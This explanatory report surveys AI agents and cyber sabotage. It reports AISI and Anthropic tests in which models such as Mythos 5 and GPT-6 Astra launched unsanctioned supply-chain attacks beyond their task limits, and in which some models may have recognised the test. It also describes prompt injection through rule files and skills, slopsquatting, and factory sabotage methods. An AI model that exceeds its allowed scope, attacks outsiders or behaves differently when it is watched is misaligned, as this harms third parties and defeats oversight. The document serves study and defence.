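
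Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is less independent than two separate reports would suggest. Both have arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. AISI was still sharing its transcripts with METR in October, so the published accounts of these two incidents come from the organisations that ran the tests or made the models.

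### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published in September, describes tests for the same behaviour in OpenAI's new flagship model before its public release. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the outside world, so the tests put no one at risk. AISI again switched off the classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

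Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning had noted that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, so the 29.2% partly reflects how the simulated supervisor behaved.

In its own evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. AISI found the opposite for one type of attack with the filters off, and both findings could be correct.

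The October follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues extended the simulations to eight models and 100 scenarios. Each model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. The rates for Astra and Sol are close to those from September, but AISI used the same simulation tool both times, so any flaw in the tool could have affected both results.

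Some of the low attack rates may be due to inability. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that AISI was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

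Astra, by contrast, wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was correct. A model that attacks a developer it takes to be imaginary might not attack a real one. Astra's awareness of the simulation only partly excuses the attacks, because they still broke the task's limits and Mythos 5 had wrongly called real people simulated.

### Bad tests or reckless models

The tests gave the agents nearly everything they needed to do harm. The prompts asked for hacking, the tasks were hard and sometimes looked impossible, and the agents had internet access with the usual filters off. Anthropic's agents had also been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic believes, almost certainly correctly, that its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour in its test.

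Test design does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, every model faced the same kind of challenge with its filters off, yet Mythos 5 attacked in most runs and Opus 5 hardly ever did. The misconfigured prompts affected only some of the runs in July. The replays also make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 was sincerely mistaken about the simulation, because it kept attacking after researchers had added 16 pieces of evidence against that belief.

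Anthropic calls the behaviour recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The term fits Mythos 5's actions well. The claim that the model engaged in motivated reasoning is less secure, because much of the evidence is the model's own words, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to verify. They also lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the model's training and found no single one.

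The two explanations suggest different remedies, isolation and better training, and a tester can apply both. Isolation protects outsiders whatever the model does. Better training would matter most where isolation is impossible, such as when a coding agent needs the internet to work.

### What the tests can show about ordinary use

AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also tested the safeguards in its public products and found that the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, its publicly released model, would have blocked all three main incidents, while those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic ran these tests on its own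 products after it knew what the attacks looked like.

In simulations, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs on Anthropic's task and tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs in AISI's scenarios. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests counted different things and Anthropic's task had no permitted solution. Changing the task can greatly change the same model's rate, so the percentages from the simulations should not be used to estimate how often it would take such actions in ordinary use.

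The tests show that an agent can decide without prompting to attack a supplier, invent people to support the attack, and persist for days. AISI (2026) argues that this matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. A coding agent in a company may well have internet access, a summary of its own failed attempts and permission to publish packages. It normally lacks an instruction to hack something, and that difference could be decisive. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity challenges, so they offer no evidence about other work. A useful next experiment would give agents a difficult but ordinary programming task that they could finish more easily by tampering with someone else's package.

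AISI has meanwhile changed its tests. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later exercise in which a setup error gave models more access than AISI had planned. AISI had switched the internet off this time, so the models gained extra access only to the simulated network.

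## Experiments on coding agents that choose or install packages

A coding agent can bring malicious code into a company by installing the wrong package during an ordinary programming task. The model may get the package's name wrong by itself, or an attacker may have planted the name in something the agent reads. Researchers have measured both, mostly in experiments that put nobody at risk.

### Why models invent package names

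A language model produces a package name by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data. It doesn't look the name up unless it uses a tool to do so. Package names follow loose conventions, so a false name can look very likely. Eriksen describes an invented package, react-codeshift, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, and thinks a model blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Churilov (2026) suggests in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that another cause is that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and several AI companies train on the same tutorials.

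Package hallucination does no harm while the invented name stays unregistered, because the installation fails. The danger comes from slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers the invented name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attack works only if a model later generates the same name for someone else.

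Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested how often models repeat invented package names. They took 500 prompts that had each produced an invented name and ran each prompt ten more times. The name recurred all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Real developers would word their requests differently, so this probably overstates how often two of them would get the same name. The researchers also restricted the models to their most probable words, which slightly raised the rate of invented names. A false name is therefore often the model's most probable output, which would explain why it recurs.

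### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

The same paper was the first to measure the problem at scale. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code and asked each model which packages the code or the task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries, including 205,474 distinct invented names. The rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These rates are minimums because invented names that attackers had already registered counted as real.

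In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses contained at least one such name. Commercial models had hardly improved on the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 3.59%, but DeepSeek had caught up with them. The comparison over time is rough because most of the names in the earlier study came from asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov took his from installation commands and import statements, the lines that load a package into a program. He also left out the largest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

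Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight of them. Wrongly counting Python's built-in modules as hallucinations would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth when he corrected similar errors, so differences of a few points between studies may come from how hallucinations were counted.

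The rate of invented package names varies with the programming language, but studies disagree on which language has the higher rate. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), while Churilov found the reverse for all five of his models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this work to Rust packages, cites an earlier comparison by Krishna and colleagues that also found that the rate varies with the language, the model and the model's size.

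Researchers disagree more about whether newer models still invent the same package names repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, so an attacker who registered one could catch customers of several AI companies. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), by contrast, newer models given prompts from real chatbot conversations invented fewer names, and most of those appeared only once. The prompts may explain the difference. A language model wrote about half of Churilov's prompts from package descriptions, and these produced more invented names than the questions programmers had actually asked.

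### Whether anyone exploits the names

Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026. In about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. One of the packages contained malware, which npm had removed, and two were empty. He did not inspect the other 22, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. His models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

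Part of Churilov's list was accidentally public during those months, which let him check whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. People registered about 1% of the names in each group, published and unpublished. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The best-documented case is react-codeshift, a nonexistent package. Eriksen, of the security firm Aikido, found 237 GitHub repositories containing instructions for AI agents to run it. He traced them all to one change in October 2025, when somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a project. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Almost all the other repositories were copies of that project, so the count shows how far one error spread and can't be used to estimate how often models make it.

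Eriksen registered the name himself in January 2026, with a harmless package. After the usual first-day burst of downloads by automated scanners, the package continued to get one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but download counts don't show who made the request. Spracklen and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and built it into other software.

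These cases prove that the route exists, since computers fetched packages that a model had made up, but none has a documented victim. Even the malware that Churilov found may have come from someone who chose the name without consulting a model.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows which part of the risk matters most. The expected number of malicious installations is the number of coding requests multiplied by three probabilities: that the response contains an invented package name, that an attacker has registered that name, and that the developer or agent installs the package without checking it. The calculation uses 3% for the first, which is within Churilov's range, and assumes 50% for the third, which nobody has measured well. The table shows the results for different values of the second.

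| Case | Chance that an attacker holds the name | Malicious installations per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one known malicious package counts | 0.04% (1 of 2,282) | about 7 |
| All 22 uninspected packages are malicious too | 1% (23 of 2,282) | about 150 |
| Attackers register the names that models invent most | 10% (assumed) | about 1,500 |

The first two cases assume that all names are equally common and that every package stays available throughout, although npm removed the known one. The third case's assumption is plausible because 104 names account for 42% of the mentions, but the registries block some of those names. None of the totals is a forecast. Making every installation automatic would only double the totals, while an attacker who picked common names could raise the first total more than two-hundredfold.

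### What agents do with dependencies

The calculation also assumes that each request gives the agent a new chance to add a package, which is often false for agents working on existing software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests written by agents. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. This count would miss a package that an agent installed and then abandoned, because a pull request contains finished work.

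Agents also choose vulnerable versions of real packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, and people did so 1.6% of the time. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, with 36.8% needing a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% for people. These choices are accidental, but an attacker could exploit the vulnerabilities they introduce.

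Churilov thinks coding agents could eliminate invented package names by searching the web or querying a registry, but he did not test this. In *Slopsquatting*, published by the security vendor Trend Micro, Park tested coding agents that could reason at length and search the web. One still invented a package, and the installation failed only because nobody had registered the name.

Results for skills are more discouraging. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) covers 15,000 prompts given to four models on their own and to eight agent set-ups. On average, 36.0% of the distinct skill names from the models and 36.9% of those from the agents were invented, so the agents' extra tools did not lower the rate. The rate ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. Skills became a standard format only in December 2025, so most models had probably seen few real names in training.

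An assistant can make a similar error when a user asks it to fetch a GitHub repository by its short name and it has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models named the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. The researchers found that anyone could register some of these false addresses, and that commercial assistants ran commands containing such errors. SecurityWeek reports that different models tended to produce the same false names. Testing on new repositories makes errors more likely, but people do ask for repositories that have just become popular.

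### Instructions hidden in text that agents read

An attacker can influence which packages an agent chooses without waiting for the model to make a mistake. The packages in the PromptMink campaign were apparently written to appeal to agents, and several experiments have tested more direct ways of steering an agent's choice.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave commercial coding agents ordinary-looking projects and asked them to install whatever each project needed. The attack was entirely in the setup files and documentation. Agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but some let through names that looked like alternative spellings of real ones. When the instructions pointed to an untrusted server instead of the official registry, almost all of the agents installed from it.

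The result also depended on the harness, the software around a model that runs its commands and controls its permissions. With the same model, changing the harness cut detection of one untrusted server from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. For another server, the same change raised detection from 0 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. The samples are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company that wants to know how its agent will behave therefore has to test the model in the harness it will use.

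Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, altered rule files, which tell an agent how to work on a project. Developers often download these files from strangers. On tasks that would normally use a well-known package, agents imported the researchers' substitute 79% of the time on average. The substitute, which only printed a message, also ran in 68% of the tasks where the agent's code would otherwise have worked. Cruder planted instructions succeeded only about 15% of the time.

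Several conditions helped the attack. These averages come from five open models of modest size, tested with a local copy of the registry and all requests for human confirmation switched off. The researchers also refined their text on the same model and harness they attacked, though they report that it worked on others. Despite the paper's title, the models followed an instruction to use a particular package rather than hallucinating one, so better knowledge of real package names might not have prevented the attack.

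An experiment with altered skills supports this. In Liu, Hsu and colleagues' *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented no packages on one set of prompts when it had a normal skill, but named the attacker's package in every response to that set when the skill was altered. Phi-4-mini, a smaller model that invented names in 14% of its responses, named the attacker's package only 35% of the time. Perhaps the larger model was better at following instructions. Liu and colleagues generated code without installing anything. In their main tests, they also dropped the requirement that the planted text be inconspicuous, so a reviewer might well notice it, and they present the rates as an upper bound.

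All three experiments begin after the developer has accepted the altered file, so they don't show how often developers accept one. The spread of react-codeshift suggests that people copy such files without reading them closely, although the error in that case was accidental.

### Which checks close the route

Checking that a package exists is the easiest defence, but on its own it does little against slopsquatting. It rejects unregistered names, which the installer would have rejected anyway, and accepts a name as soon as an attacker registers it. The check is more useful before someone publishes a skill or tutorial, where it would have caught the name react-codeshift before it was first copied.

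Developers can also try to make models invent fewer package names. In the tests on eight small models, giving them retrieved information cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while another technique raised it to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a check that runs while the model writes and aims to eliminate invented names. Methods that rely on the registry to tell real names from false ones have the same weakness as the existence check. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a partial solution, an agent that also examines a package's metadata and tries again if the package looks suspicious. This could expose a package registered last week, but perhaps not one that an attacker had prepared a year ahead.

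Bagmar and Saraf got the best results from a fixed program that checks the name, source and version of every package before any of its code runs. It closed most of the gaps they had found, and none of the harnesses they tested had such a check built in. Security warnings in the prompt helped only against the danger they mentioned. For example, a warning about versions raised detection of vulnerable versions from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

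A model can't overlook a fixed rule, but the rule has to be the right one. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent from declaring anything except the latest version of a package, because prompting the agent to use the latest version doesn't guarantee that it will. This protects against old vulnerabilities, but it would also make the agent use a malicious release in the minutes before the registry removes it, which is a reason to delay adopting new versions.

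Asking a person to confirm each installation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since Eriksen expects most people to approve without thinking. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detectors of planted instructions either missed most of the altered rule files or raised many false alarms. Limiting what an agent can install is probably easier than recognising every bad instruction it might read. If an agent can install only packages from a reviewed list, it will be unable to install a package under an invented or planted name, but someone must review each addition to the list. Such a list would not have stopped the attack on Mastra, whose malicious versions appeared under names that developers already trusted.

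## Sabotage of manufacturing: past attacks and laboratory demonstrations

A malicious package can give an attacker control of a factory computer, but to produce a defective part, the attacker must also know the process well enough to choose a damaging change and get that change past inspection. An attacker who only wants to stop production can delete files instead, but the factory will notice at once and restore them. Making parts that fail months later in a customer's machine is much harder but could do more harm.

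### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzed the malware's code alongside footage of the plant and background on the enrichment process. He describes two attack routines that both strained the centrifuges' rotors.

Someone submitted the earlier version to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, when no antivirus company understood it. It took over the controllers of the system that protected the plant from the effects of broken centrifuges, and closed valves so that gas pressure rose. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators and automatic alarms received normal values. The later routine, from 2009, was much simpler. About once a month it changed the rotors' speed, first running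 them about a third too fast and the next time slowing them almost to a standstill and back. Meanwhile, it suspended the controllers' normal program, so a display that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the old speed.

Langner thinks the attackers reached the plant through its contractors, whose laptops and USB sticks were less protected than the plant itself. The contractors would then have carried the malware in on these devices and connected them to the plant's most critical systems.

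The methods for taking over a controller were general, and Langner warns that others could copy them. The hard part was knowing what to make the controllers do. This required understanding how the valves, sensors and pressure controllers worked together, including workarounds that Iranian engineers had devised for their unreliable machines. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working copy of part of the plant, with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. He infers this from the code, without documentary proof, but the inference is persuasive. A small oversight would have made the first routine useless, or crashed a controller and exposed the attack. The knowledge also went out of date when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have disabled the first routine.

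The attackers seem to have held back so that nobody would recognise the sabotage. Langner thinks they wanted to wear the centrifuges out early, since destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause. Iran could also have replaced the destroyed centrifuges, because in the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock. The centrifuges were an obsolete design that often broke anyway, so a few more failures would have looked normal.

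That also makes it hard to say what Stuxnet achieved. Langner estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by two years, but concedes that nobody has published the number of infected controllers and that the problems international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

Langner argues that non-state attackers could carry out a similar attack. A less ambitious attacker could accept a lower chance of success and target power stations or chemical plants, which use standard equipment from a few suppliers. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his prediction that once the attack code was packaged into easy-to-use tools, the skill needed to use it would "drop dramatically". His argument is more convincing for attacks that shut a plant down than for hidden damage, because damaging a product unnoticed requires methods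 specific to that product.

### Tampering with printed parts

An attacker who wants to sabotage a 3D-printed part can learn the process with far fewer resources. In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) played both the attacker and the victim, a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers for his drone and uses the same computer for email. They sent him a malicious program disguised as a PDF, which gave them control of the computer when he opened it. Then they copied the propeller's design file, added a hidden internal defect and put the altered file back. The printer followed the altered file correctly and produced a defective propeller.

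The researchers found a suitable defect by trial and error. Their first attempt hardly affected the propeller, and some later versions broke within seconds, too soon to be useful. In laboratory tests with the drone taped to a table, a normal propeller ran at over 15,000 revolutions per minute for more than five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457. The researchers then flew the drone with three normal propellers and one sabotaged one. The sabotaged propeller broke after 1 minute and 43 seconds, during the fourth rapid climb. The drone fell from a considerable height, which destroyed a motor and the camera.

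One flight can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the whole attack is possible on real equipment. The researchers claim only that the defect would pass a simple visual check, and they note that makers of functional parts usually finish with a test such as an ultrasonic scan. The printer cost about $1,250 and the drone about $500, so an attacker could buy exact copies of both and experiment until the attack worked. If Langner is right, Stuxnet's makers had to build part of an enrichment plant to test theirs.

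In *FLAW3D*, Pearce, Yanamandra and colleagues (2021) attacked the printer itself rather than the design file. They hid malicious code in the bootloader, a small program that starts the printer's controller and installs its main software. The code was under 1.7 kilobytes and targeted a family of more than 100 printer models. It changed how the printer laid down material, which cut the tensile strength of printed parts (the pull they withstand before breaking) by up to 50%. This result comes from desktop printers, which are very different from the machines that make aircraft parts.

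Comparing the design file with the original would not reveal this attack. An audit of the printer's main software might also miss it, because the bootloader is separate and often comes precompiled, so users can't read its source code. Someone must install the corrupted bootloader. Pearce and colleagues suggest that an insider at the printer's manufacturer or a malicious user with access to the machine could do this, or that a website could offer a corrupted copy for download. Using a website would be an ordinary software supply-chain attack that results in weak parts.

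### Attacks on machine learning in factories

Many visual inspection systems use a machine learning model that learns what normal products look like and scores each new photograph for how abnormal it is. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tested how well these models work when an attacker makes changes to the photographs that are too small for a person to see. They measured how well each model ranked defective products above good ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. PatchCore, an existing method, scored 99.1% on a standard set of industrial images but 3.9% under attack. It did far worse than guessing because the attack raised the abnormality scores of good products and lowered those of defective ones.

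The researchers trained their own model to resist such changes, and it scored 71.1% under attack. It scored only 88.1% on untouched images, 11 points below PatchCore. A factory that adopted it would gain protection against an attack that might never happen, but its routine inspections would be less accurate.

The attack also requires a lot of access, because the attacker must use the model's internal calculations to work out the changes and then apply them after the camera has taken the picture. An intruder with that access might find it easier to alter the recorded verdict. All these results come from image datasets, not production lines, and *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a gap between such datasets and real factories, partly because the datasets contain too few real defects.

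Predictive maintenance software uses sensor readings to estimate how long a machine will keep working. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied an AI agent that reads these estimates, looks up the relevant procedure and orders the work. It tested two attacks using data from simulated jet engines. In the first, a simple rule stood in for the agent, and a small fixed disturbance to the sensor readings changed the decision to immediate maintenance in 70% of the samples from healthy engines. In the second, false instructions planted in the maintenance documents led the undefended agent to choose the urgency the attacker wanted in 39% of queries. Even without an attack, the agent recommended an overhaul in all 300 queries and got the urgency wrong in 68% of them.

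The researchers put the cost of unnecessary maintenance at $200 and the cost of an unexpected failure at $50,000. They therefore also calculated how often an attacker who knew the alarm thresholds could make a failing engine look healthy. If the software only checked that each estimate was within a plausible range, the attacker could do so in 15% of the samples from engines close to failure.

Their own monitor brought this down to zero by applying the physical rule that a worn engine's remaining life doesn't go up. It also cut the share of healthy samples in which the attacker could cause a false alarm from 53% to under 5%. But an attacker who shifted the readings a little at a time could still cause false alarms in 64% of the healthy samples, because the monitor compares each reading with earlier ones it has accepted. To counter the planted instructions, the researchers added a fixed check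 outside the model that compared the agent's decision with one derived from the sensor data. This stopped every attempt to change the urgency, which its design guaranteed, but it did not stop instructions that changed something else, such as a part number.

### Language models that write machine instructions

Language models can now write instructions for manufacturing machines. *GLLM* (2025) describes a tool that turns a plain-language request into G-code, the language that controls cutting machines and many 3D printers. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) discusses models that write programs for industrial controllers. GPT-4 often produced code that failed to compile or lacked safety components. Adding formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program meets its requirements, raised the success rate from 50% to 72%. Newer models probably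 make fewer mistakes.

Someone who relies on a model because they can't write G-code will also struggle to check the model's output. An attacker who had poisoned or misled the model could put a defect into the instructions without touching the design file. Both works are about honest use, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

Attackers can use language models to write malicious programs for controllers. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) examined 883 such scripts from earlier work by Cook and colleagues, who had generated them with five models and tested scripts on live controllers. Depending on how strictly mismatches were counted, 14.2% to 20.4% of the scripts used a library meant for another manufacturer's equipment. Rashid and colleagues looked more closely at some of the mismatched scripts and found that nearly all called real functions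 in real packages, so a check for invented names would not have caught them. They didn't run the scripts, and some of the mismatched ones may still work.

A working script can send commands to a controller, but the attacker still has to know which commands would spoil the product. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct a controller's program from recordings of its input and output signals. It covers 47 programs, which ran on an ordinary computer with no plant equipment. The method is for plants that have lost the source code of their old controllers, and a reconstructed program could also help engineers recognise tampering. An intruder who had recorded the same signals could use the method to learn how the plant's controls work. But the reconstructed program wouldn't necessarily show how much strain a rotor can take, which Stuxnet's makers probably had to find out by testing.

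### Detecting a change with a control chart

Manufacturers had ways to detect process drift long before anyone worried about hackers. One is the control chart, which plots measurements of a product in the order it was made, with upper and lower limits usually set three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how much the product normally varies. A point outside the limits prompts someone to investigate.

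Suppose a factory makes steel shafts with an average diameter of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. The limits are then 19.97 mm and 20.03 mm. If the diameters follow a bell curve, 0.27% of normal shafts will fall outside these limits by chance, so the chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 shafts (1 ÷ 0.0027).

Now suppose a saboteur or a worn tool raises the average to 20.01 mm. The upper limit is then only two standard deviations away, and 2.28% of shafts exceed it. The factory will measure about 44 shafts (1 ÷ 0.0228) on average before the alarm goes off, and there is a 36% chance that the first 44 all pass.

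The factory can do better by measuring four shafts at a time and plotting their average. Averages of four vary half as much as single shafts, so the limits can be tightened to 19.985 mm and 20.015 mm. Samples from the altered process now exceed the upper limit 15.87% of the time, so the alarm comes after about 6.3 samples on average, or 25 shafts. At one sample an hour, that takes a little over six hours.

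These figures apply to a steady change in something the factory measures. A chart of diameters would not reveal weak material inside a shaft of the right size. Detection is also slower where the normal variation is large. At Natanz, for example, centrifuges broke so often that extra breakages were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

The calculation also assumes that the measurements are genuine. A chart fed with Stuxnet's replayed readings would have shown a normal process throughout the attack. Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly, so software that looked for exact repeats might have caught the 21-second loop, but this check would work only against a crude forgery. It is safer to take some measurements with instruments that the attacker can't reach. Langner points out that staff at Natanz could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective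 headsets.

### Independent measurements

Side-channel monitoring can detect sabotage from the physical traces a machine gives off as it works, such as sound or vibration. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes one such system, KCAD, which compares a 3D printer's emissions with the patterns expected from its instructions. This works well against an attack like FLAW3D, where the printer departs from correct instructions. KCAD would have caught the sabotaged propeller only if the expected patterns had come from a separate, clean copy of the design.

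*LLM-ADAM* (2026) instead uses language models to read the printer's instructions before printing starts. This could reveal a suspicious edit to the instructions but not a corrupted printer, so a factory worried about both attacks would need both kinds of check.

It is unclear how small a defect such monitoring can find. In an earlier experiment that Belikovetsky and colleagues mention, researchers used a printer's sound to work out its movements. They identified the direction correctly 78% of the time and misjudged the length by about 18% on average. They were trying to steal an unknown design, which is harder than checking for an expected sound, but errors of that size would hide a subtle change.

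Testers can also measure a part's strength directly by loading it until it breaks. This works whatever the attacker has done to the files or the controller, if the testing equipment is independent. The drone researchers' bench test broke a sabotaged propeller in about ten seconds, and a buyer could have run the same test.

But the factory can't sell a part it has broken, so it can break only a sample. If every part comes from the same altered file, breaking one or two may reveal the flaw. If only one part in 100 is bad, testers who break 20 at random have about an 18% chance of including a bad one, and they would have to break about 300 to raise that to 95%. For parts whose failure could kill someone, it makes more sense to scan every one with ultrasound, which does no damage. The scanner's results also pass through a computer, which the factory would have to keep separate from the network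 that runs its printers.

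## AI in attacks on industrial plants: simulations and a real intrusion

The main protection that plants have against hackers is the separation of their networks. Many factories and utilities have an office network (IT), which staff use for email, orders and accounts, and a separate network that runs the machinery (OT). Someone who breaks into the office network still has to cross into the plant network and then work out how to damage the plant. AI could help with either task, and in 2026 a simulated plant and a hacked water utility in Mexico provided some early evidence of how much.

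### Controllers and the plant boundary

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small purpose-built computers, control much industrial machinery. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short program and adjusts valves, motors or heaters. In a waterworks, it might start a pump when the level in a tank falls below two metres. Operators can monitor the process and change settings on screens, and engineers load new programs from a workstation.

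A plant's office and control networks are rarely completely separate. Managers want production figures in the office, and contractors want to log in remotely, so plants install gateways that pass data between the networks. Anyone who takes over a gateway may be able to read data from the machinery or even send it commands.

As with Stuxnet, the hard part is then knowing which command does damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates this with two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder forced refrigeration valves to stay open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The ZionSiphon malware, written to attack water plants, deleted itself because of an error in its code, and its function for raising chlorine levels only added text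 to a file. The article mentions no use of AI in either case.

Attacks that reach the machinery are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites security vendor Waterfall's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

### Cooling Tower

AISI has built cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

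In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this does not necessarily mean the model is weak at OT, because it got stuck in the range's IT sections and never reached the controllers.

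In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, and The Last Ones in six. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement came without a new model release, so test results can go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

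Both ranges are easier than a real target. The model starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real intruder who failed seven times out of ten might well alert someone before succeeding. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and thinks a higher limit would probably have improved the results.

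Cooling Tower also has no real machinery. A simulated process can respond only in ways its designers built in, so it can't replace the tests on real equipment that Stuxnet probably required. Completing the range shows that a model can get through an undefended network and attack a simulated control system. It is much weaker evidence that the model could choose the settings that would ruin a particular pump.

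Later models have done well on The Last Ones, the corporate range. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, quotes Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5, which reports that the model succeeded eight times in ten. The range doesn't include an industrial plant, so these results don't measure skill with controllers, but they suggest that the office sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April would be less of an obstacle now.

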